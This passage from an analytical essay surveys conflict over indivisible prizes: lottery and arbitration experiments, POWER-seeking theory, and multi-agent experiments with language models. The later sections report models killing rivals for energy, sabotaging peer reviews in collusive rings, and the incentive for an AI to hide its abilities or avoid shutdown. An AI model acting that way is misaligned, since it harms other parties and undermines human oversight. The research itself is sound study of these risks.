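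The players in that experiment could not reject the result. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) let players do so. They put 198 students into fixed pairs of equal strength for 30 rounds, with a new prize of 100 in each round. After a coin toss, either player could reject the result and start a contest, which should have been worth 25 to each player. In one version, every pair had a coin toss. In the others, a toss took place only if both players chose it, and in one of these it cost each player 5.

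| | Automatic toss | Optional, free toss | Optional toss costing 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds that ended in a contest | 46% | 59% | 80% |

These figures come from rounds 5 to 29. If players cared only about money and reasoned backwards from the last round, no loser would have accepted, yet most did. Repetition probably made losers more willing to accept. A loser who accepted gave up an expected 25 but could expect to gain 25 in each later round that the pair settled by a toss instead of a contest, so one more round of cooperation made up for the loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how rivals would behave if they contested one prize only once.

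Losers accepted the result more often when both players had paid for the toss. Kimbrough and colleagues think the best explanation is that paying signals a willingness to cooperate. They suggest that anyone designing a way to resolve conflicts should consider making the parties invest in it. But the fee discouraged most pairs from using the toss, and contests became more common overall. A mediator who wanted as few contests as possible would do better to offer the toss for free.

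In the version with a fee, a pair that paid for a toss and accepted the result could earn at most 90 per round in total. Five pairs earned more than that in these rounds without ever paying for a toss, by spending very little in the contest. If both players spend 1, each has an even chance of winning, as with a toss, and the pair gives up only 2 in total.

### Experiments with side payments

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, let one player offer the other money to stay out of a similar contest for a prize of 60. Each player could expect 15 from the contest, so if the payment was binding, the proposer should have offered 15 and kept 45. Proposers made more equal offers, but about 30% of responders still rejected them, which led to a contest. As in the ultimatum game, people may turn down a profitable offer they consider unfair, even when the prize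 has no sacred meaning.

In another version, the responder could take the money and compete anyway, so a proposer who expected this would offer nothing. Non-binding payments still reduced waste, but by less than binding ones.

A payment that can't guarantee peace may still make a fight less destructive. With binding payments, 87% of the money players saved came from avoiding contests. With non-binding payments, only 39% did, and the rest came from spending less in the contests that took place.

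### What enforcement adds

Powell compares a binding draw to binding arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. Suppose A and B disagree over a contract worth 100,000, and A would win in court with probability 0.6. Going to court would cost each of them 15,000, and arbitration 5,000. In court, A expects 45,000 and B expects 25,000. If their chances are the same in arbitration, A expects 55,000 and B expects 35,000.

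If the decision isn't binding, this gain disappears. If B loses the arbitration, it can still expect 25,000 from going to court, so it sues, and A would do the same if it lost. The parties then pay for both procedures, and each would have been 5,000 better off going straight to court.

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields compare arbitration to their coin toss because arbitrators can be unpredictable. They infer from their results that parties will agree to arbitration only if it gives them roughly the same chance of winning as they would have without it. In the example, A accepts arbitration if its chance of winning is at least 50%, and B accepts if A's chance is no more than 70%.

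Rivals without a court need another way to make the loser accept the result of the draw. In the contest over a prize worth 1, a third party could threaten to fine a loser who fights. The fine would have to be at least 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B, or twice that if the third party would collect it only half the time. The agents could deposit these amounts before the draw, but two princes with no wealth outside the disputed kingdom would have nothing to deposit.

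A powerful ally could instead promise to defend whoever won the draw. Suppose this reduced the loser's chance of winning a fight to 0.1. If the fight only destroyed a fifth of the prize, fighting would still be worth 0.08 to the loser, but it would no longer be worthwhile if it also did the loser more than 0.08 of harm whoever won. So the ally only has to make the expected harm from rebelling greater than the expected gain. The promise has to be credible, though, and the ally must not want the prize for itself.

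Enforcement can't help if agents disagree too much about the odds to choose a lottery, or if they would rather fight than let chance decide. As Kimbrough and Sheremeta note, enforcement also has costs, which may be so high that even a binding agreement fails to prevent conflict. A and B could together pay a guarantor up to 0.2, the amount they would otherwise lose by fighting.

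## Rivalry for power among artificial agents

National pride, domestic politics and religious duty help explain human conflicts over power. A computer program may have none of these motives, so researchers have asked whether artificial agents would compete for power whatever their goals. To study this, they needed a measure of power that doesn't depend on any particular goal.

### Power over many possible goals

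Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2021 and called it POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word. It is the best payoff an agent could reach from its present position, averaged over the many goals it might have. Edouard Harris compares the agent to a person who doesn't yet know what they will want in life. That person would benefit from money, friends and useful knowledge, which help with almost any ambition.

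Let R(s) be the reward an agent gets in position s, and let V(s) be the highest discounted total of rewards it could collect starting from s. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over the agent's possible goals.

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. An agent certain to get a reward of 0.7 at every step would have a POWER of 0.7.

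Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid looks only one step ahead, and each square holds a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent can stay where it is or move to an adjacent square. It has three options in a corner, and the best of three random rewards averages 0.75. In the centre it has five, and the best averages 0.83. The centre therefore gives it more POWER, although we don't know which square it will want to reach. An agent that looks further ahead cares more about how quickly it can get to any part of the grid. Harris found that such an agent's POWER was concentrated in a few central positions, which several far-sighted agents might all want to occupy.

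### Wholly opposed goals

What an agent can achieve also depends on what other agents do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos extended the measure to settings with several agents, under Turner's guidance. He holds the other agents' strategies fixed and takes the highest expected payoff an agent could get against them, again averaged over its possible goals, so an agent can have high POWER even if it plays badly.

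His theorem covers games in which the agents' payoffs add up to a constant c, whatever their goals are and whatever they do. In such games,

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c,

and the two sides are equal exactly when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Each agent's best reply earns at least as much as the strategy it is using. The strategies in use earn c in total, so the best replies, each measured against the others' current strategies, add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if no agent has a better reply than its present strategy, which is what an equilibrium means.

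In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If Alice and Bob both toss their coins, neither can do better than an even chance of winning, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1. If both always play heads, Alice wins every time, but Bob could win every time by switching to tails. Each then has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, even though only one of them can win.

Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop missing opportunities. But total POWER doesn't have to fall each time an agent improves. Suppose Alice always plays heads while Bob tosses his coin. Her POWER is 0.5 and his is 1. If Bob improves by always playing tails, Alice could win every time by playing tails too, so her POWER rises to 1 and the total rises from 1.5 to 2.

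One reader objected that the theorem only formalises the obvious point that better play by others in a constant-sum game makes it harder for an agent to get what it wants. Turner replied that he valued having a proof of the intuition, and the result had surprised him because he had expected total power to be constant even away from equilibrium. Stavrianos added that constant-sum games were one extreme of a more general theory he hoped to develop, in which the scarcity of power would depend on how similar the agents' goals were.

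The objection is fair if we consider the theorem alone, since it assumes that the agents' interests are opposed without explaining why. Stavrianos suspects that agents at the other extreme, with identical goals, would have as much POWER in total as if each could choose what the others did. But in Hi-lo, if both agents pick the option that pays 1, neither can reach 10 by changing only its own choice. Each then has a POWER of only 1 because they coordinated badly, even though they aren't in conflict.

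### Unrelated goals in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents with unrelated goals in a maze with 31 cells, which allows 961 pairs of positions. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster. Each agent's reward depended on both positions, and Harris and Suo drew the two agents' rewards independently and at random.

The slow agent first learned the best strategy for each of its possible goals while the fast agent moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the slow agent's strategies and let the fast agent learn the best replies to them. They calculated both agents' POWER at every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents valued the same positions, while −1 would mean that any gain in one agent's POWER came with a loss in the other's.

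| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (δ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (δ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, although the agents' goals were unrelated. When short-sighted agents could share a cell, the fast agent had the most POWER at junctions, and the slow agent's position had little effect on this. The slow agent had the least POWER when the fast agent was at a junction.

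Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because each lost options by standing next to the other, so both valued keeping apart. It made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse, because the fast agent could now stand at the mouth of a dead-end corridor and trap the slow one inside. The fast agent's POWER was highest where it had this option. Signs of the option appeared fairly abruptly once δ rose above about 0.9. The fast agent would have to give up its own freedom of movement to keep the trap closed, much as an agent may accept a loss now to weaken a rival later. Harris noted that in this case the fast agent preferred to keep its own options open, but still valued being able to trap the other.

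These results show how useful various positions would be on average, so they don't establish that an agent with a particular goal would try to weaken the other. The set-up also favours conflict, because the slow agent can't adapt to the fast one and because rewards depend on both positions. Every move by one agent changes what the other would get in every cell, so an agent can disrupt the other's plans just by moving around. Harris acknowledges that the conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, and reports that in early tests the fast agent's initial behaviour affected the results fairly strongly. All the correlations are also far from −1, so even these agents would agree in preferring some positions to others.

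### Does seeking power mean taking it from others?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents may find power useful without trying to disempower anyone. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that artificial agents would permanently disempower humanity, we would have to show that they wanted power enough to accept that result.

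Turner and colleagues proved that, for most possible reward functions, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Because shutdown leaves an agent in one state forever, the agent usually does better by avoiding it. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that this conjecture doesn't follow from the theorem. He cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

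Thorstad also questions what we learn by counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering the network. We might answer that a sophisticated agent would see these states as practically the same and wouldn't care how many there were. But then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether it would resist shutdown.

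This is a strong objection to drawing predictions from the theorem. Thorstad's case that capable systems will avoid extreme goals is weaker, because it relies partly on conversations with a language model. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how it would act when harming others would give it an advantage.

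Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He shows that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring. For example, controlling a port might be more useful than controlling a mine for some goals and less useful for others. The claim is more predictive for an agent that has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as it could from any other position, whatever its goals.

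Absolute power is also indivisible, since two agents with different goals can't both be able to bring about whatever they like. So we can most reliably predict that agents will seek power when they can't share it. But few agents are in that situation, and one with little chance of dominance may get more of what it wants by trading. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of arguments that sufficiently capable agents must do so.

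### Apples and supply centres

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents to gather apples that grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other, which earned nothing directly, but two hits removed the target from the game for a while. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and rarely when they were plentiful. Agents that put more weight on future rewards also fired more, which makes sense because the benefit of having the apples to oneself comes later. The apples were divisible, so both agents could have gained by agreeing not to fire.

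The board game Diplomacy is closer to a contest for an indivisible prize. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who gets 18 of them wins outright. Players negotiate constantly, because any two can gain by joining against the others, but no agreement is binding. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league.

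*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, changes the payoffs of the board game Diplomacy. Players earn points every year for supply centres they don't use to support armies. Each player tries to maximise its own points and there is no single winner, so two neighbours who disarm can both do well. Language models that played this version reached high total welfare, but an opponent willing to break the peace could exploit them.

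Such models can read the rules of a new game and play it immediately, whereas Leibo's agents had to learn by trial and error. Researchers have since used these models in many games where agents can sabotage, eliminate or outrank one another.

### Harm that the instructions invite

A language model that harms a rival may only be following instructions. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a prompt urging agents to report their competitors and have them removed, because "The more agents removed, the more reward you can get." A prompt like this can help test whether a system of rules withstands hostile agents, but not whether agents would become hostile on their own.

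In other games, the rules require players to harm one another. *Agent Island* (2026) describes a winner-take-all game for seven language models. In each of the first five rounds, the players talk privately and then vote to eliminate one player. The eliminated players choose the winner from the two who remain. Players can't avoid eliminating rivals, so their votes show only whom they prefer to eliminate. Because eliminated players can retaliate in the final vote, players also have a reason to stay on good terms with those they vote out.

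A prompt can also raise the stakes without suggesting any particular kind of harm. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a debate between language models all-or-nothing by telling them that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. Without being told to, the models exaggerated their merits and used inflammatory language more often than in an ordinary debate. A fair judge made this behaviour less frequent but hardly changed its overall pattern.

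### Harm that the agents choose

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents a description of their surroundings and a list of possible actions, but no goal. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more from their surroundings. Standing still used 1 unit a turn, and an agent died when it ran out. Each agent could share its energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy. In some trials, the prompt described the situation as a game.

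| | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The four other models never attacked in this test. They included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so readiness to attack did not simply increase with a model's ability.

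No one told the agents to survive or to attack, so this is better evidence that agents choose to do harm. But the experiment is small. The figures suggest only six trials for each model and prompt, in which case GPT-4o attacked five times with the ordinary prompt and once with the other. If the wording had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Listing "attack" among a handful of actions may also have suggested to the model that the story it was continuing should include a killing.

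Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, ran a much larger experiment with newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Fifty agents wrote papers for a simulated conference and reviewed one another's work for ten rounds. The conference accepted only the highest-scoring papers, so a reviewer could help its own papers by scoring a rival's too low. An audit caught 1% of dishonest reviews and barred those reviewers from submitting for two rounds. Ten of the agents were in two rings of five. Each ring's members tried to get as many of the ring's papers accepted as possible, and they could give each other top scores.

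As in the contests with many rivals described earlier, a lone saboteur gains little. If sabotage frees one place and 60 rejected papers are equally likely to take it, an agent that wrote one of them gains a 1/60 chance of acceptance. A ring member who counts the papers of all five members gains 5/60 at the same risk. Ring members did sabotage outsiders more often:

| | DeepSeek, ring members | DeepSeek, others | Qwen, ring members | Qwen, others |
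|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on submissions | 75% | 12% | 30% | 13% |
| Limit depends on past scores | 80% | 20% | 32% | 11% |
| Fixed limit, members count only their own papers | 39% | 12% | 26% | 15% |

In the bottom row, the ring had no joint goal, so its members had no more reason than anyone else to sabotage outsiders. They did so less often than when they had a joint goal, but still much more often than the other reviewers. Li and colleagues also tested agents that calculated the best choice, and among these, ring members with the same individual goal sabotaged no more than others (14% compared with 17%). Belonging to a group seems to have made the language models sabotage outsiders more than their payoffs justified.

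The limit on submissions had the opposite effects. When an agent's past scores determined how many papers it could submit, a low score did lasting damage to a rival. With this limit, the agents that calculated the best choice sabotaged rivals 61% of the time instead of 10%. The language models barely responded, although DeepSeek sabotaged modestly more often. The comparison is rough because the calculating agents took part in a larger conference, but it suggests that payoffs alone can't predict how language models will treat their rivals.

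As in the maze, the researchers presented the harmful option to the agents. The instructions described sabotage and its consequences without recommending it, so sabotage was the agents' own choice. But the prompts that told agents about their ring may have led them to assume that outsiders were opponents.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) reports a tournament in which ten agents could see one another's rankings. Agents that made fewer harmful picks tended to finish higher, but the link is uncertain because a correlation of this strength (0.55) among ten agents would arise by chance about one time in ten. Nine of the ten would have earned more if they had made no harmful picks. Agents in the lower half of the rankings made harmful picks 38% of the time and those in the upper half 37%, so falling behind didn't seem to make agents choose harm more often. Being caught and penalised didn't improve their behaviour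 in the next round. The harmful picks also may not have been attacks on rivals.

### How far payoffs explain the behaviour

Language models may also put a positive weight on others' payoffs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents whose reasoning took account of what the others would earn. It models each agent's utility as its own payoff plus a weighted estimate of the others' payoffs, with a penalty that depends on how far apart their actions are. An agent that cares about its margin over rivals would instead give their payoffs a negative weight. In a symmetrical game, the weight tends towards 1 and the agents maximise their total payoff.

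Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves the agents' situation the same, but *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that it changed how some models played the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs got smaller, while Mistral Large defected more as they got larger. When Claude 3.5 Haiku played in Vietnamese with small payoffs, it seemed to misread the numbers and tried to maximise its penalties.

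*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the combination of model and prompt language explained 17% of the variation in results, more than the size of the payoffs did. An experiment with one model and one wording is therefore weak evidence about how artificial agents in general treat their rivals. If a new payoff rule changes the agents' behaviour, researchers also need to check that a change of units or wording alone wouldn't have had the same effect.

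### Bargaining between AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing destructive conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. The organisation has since changed its priorities, but the agenda covers problems that bear directly on indivisible prizes.

One proposal is a computerised version of Powell's lottery. If A and B both trusted a program that simulated their fight, they could run it once and give the prize to the simulated winner. This would spare them the losses of a real fight and might settle disagreements about who is stronger. But the loser would have to accept the result, and each side could raise its chance of winning the simulation by overstating its strength. Revealing its true plans might also weaken a side in a real fight.

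AI systems may be better than people at solving this last problem if they can inspect one another's programs and verify that a promise will hold. The same ability could make threats more dangerous. Clifton compares the danger to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first driver to visibly throw away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it they crash. AI systems might race to commit to threats in the same way. Transparency could help rivals detect such commitments early, but it could also encourage rivals to make them, since a commitment has no effect on a rival who can't see it.

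### Bargaining with an AI that needs people less

Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people will stay well off alongside very capable AI because each side will need the other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to argue that this arrangement won't last unless the AI also cares about people.

In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Suppose the AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter of them to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most a share of the resources equal to the share of its output that depends on them. If it could produce 70% of its output without human help, it would give up as much as 30% of the resources, which is enough. An AI that could produce 80% without help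 would give up no more than 20%, leaving people worse off than before. This result doesn't depend on how much the AI can produce in total.

People may not get enough from bargaining with an AI, even if it depends heavily on them. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and an AI that competed for land and energy could leave people with less than they had before it existed. Both sides might then prefer a peaceful agreement to conflict, although people would rather the AI had never been built.

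People could also bargain by threatening to damage the AI's output. If the AI no longer needed them, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of that output to get the quarter of the resources they need. This threat would eventually become too weak unless the damage they could do grew as fast as the AI's output.

When the AI neither needs people nor fears them, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as a weight between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on the human payoff. If people need a quarter of the resources, the weight must be at least 0.28 when all the resources would give the AI 1 unit of what it wants, 0.80 when they would give it 10 units and 0.98 when they would give it 100. The exact values depend on how we measure the payoffs. The required weight rises towards 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the value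 of resources to the AI keeps growing relative to their value to people.

The resources in this model are perfectly divisible, but there may still be no agreement that both sides prefer over conflict. An independent AI that people can't hurt is like A in the contest between A and B when A is certain to win and the fight destroys nothing. A gains nothing by leaving B a share, so dividing the prize can't help.

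The transition creates a commitment problem like the one behind preventive war. If people expect the AI to offer them worse terms once it is more powerful, they may halt its development, even though both sides would prefer to continue under a binding promise of better terms. Mohseni adds that if people would halt a highly capable AI, it has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it shares their goals. He recommends making binding arrangements while people still have leverage, because later ones would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

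Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs, but replies that an AI with insatiable goals would want their land, energy and materials too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI's goals would be insatiable, which the model assumes and can't test.

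Mohseni also assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for people keep appearing, that need may never end, and trade could continue to benefit both sides. Even then, people would have much bargaining power only if the AI couldn't get their contribution elsewhere. If several groups could supply the same labour or materials, they would compete until each got no more than it would have had without an agreement.
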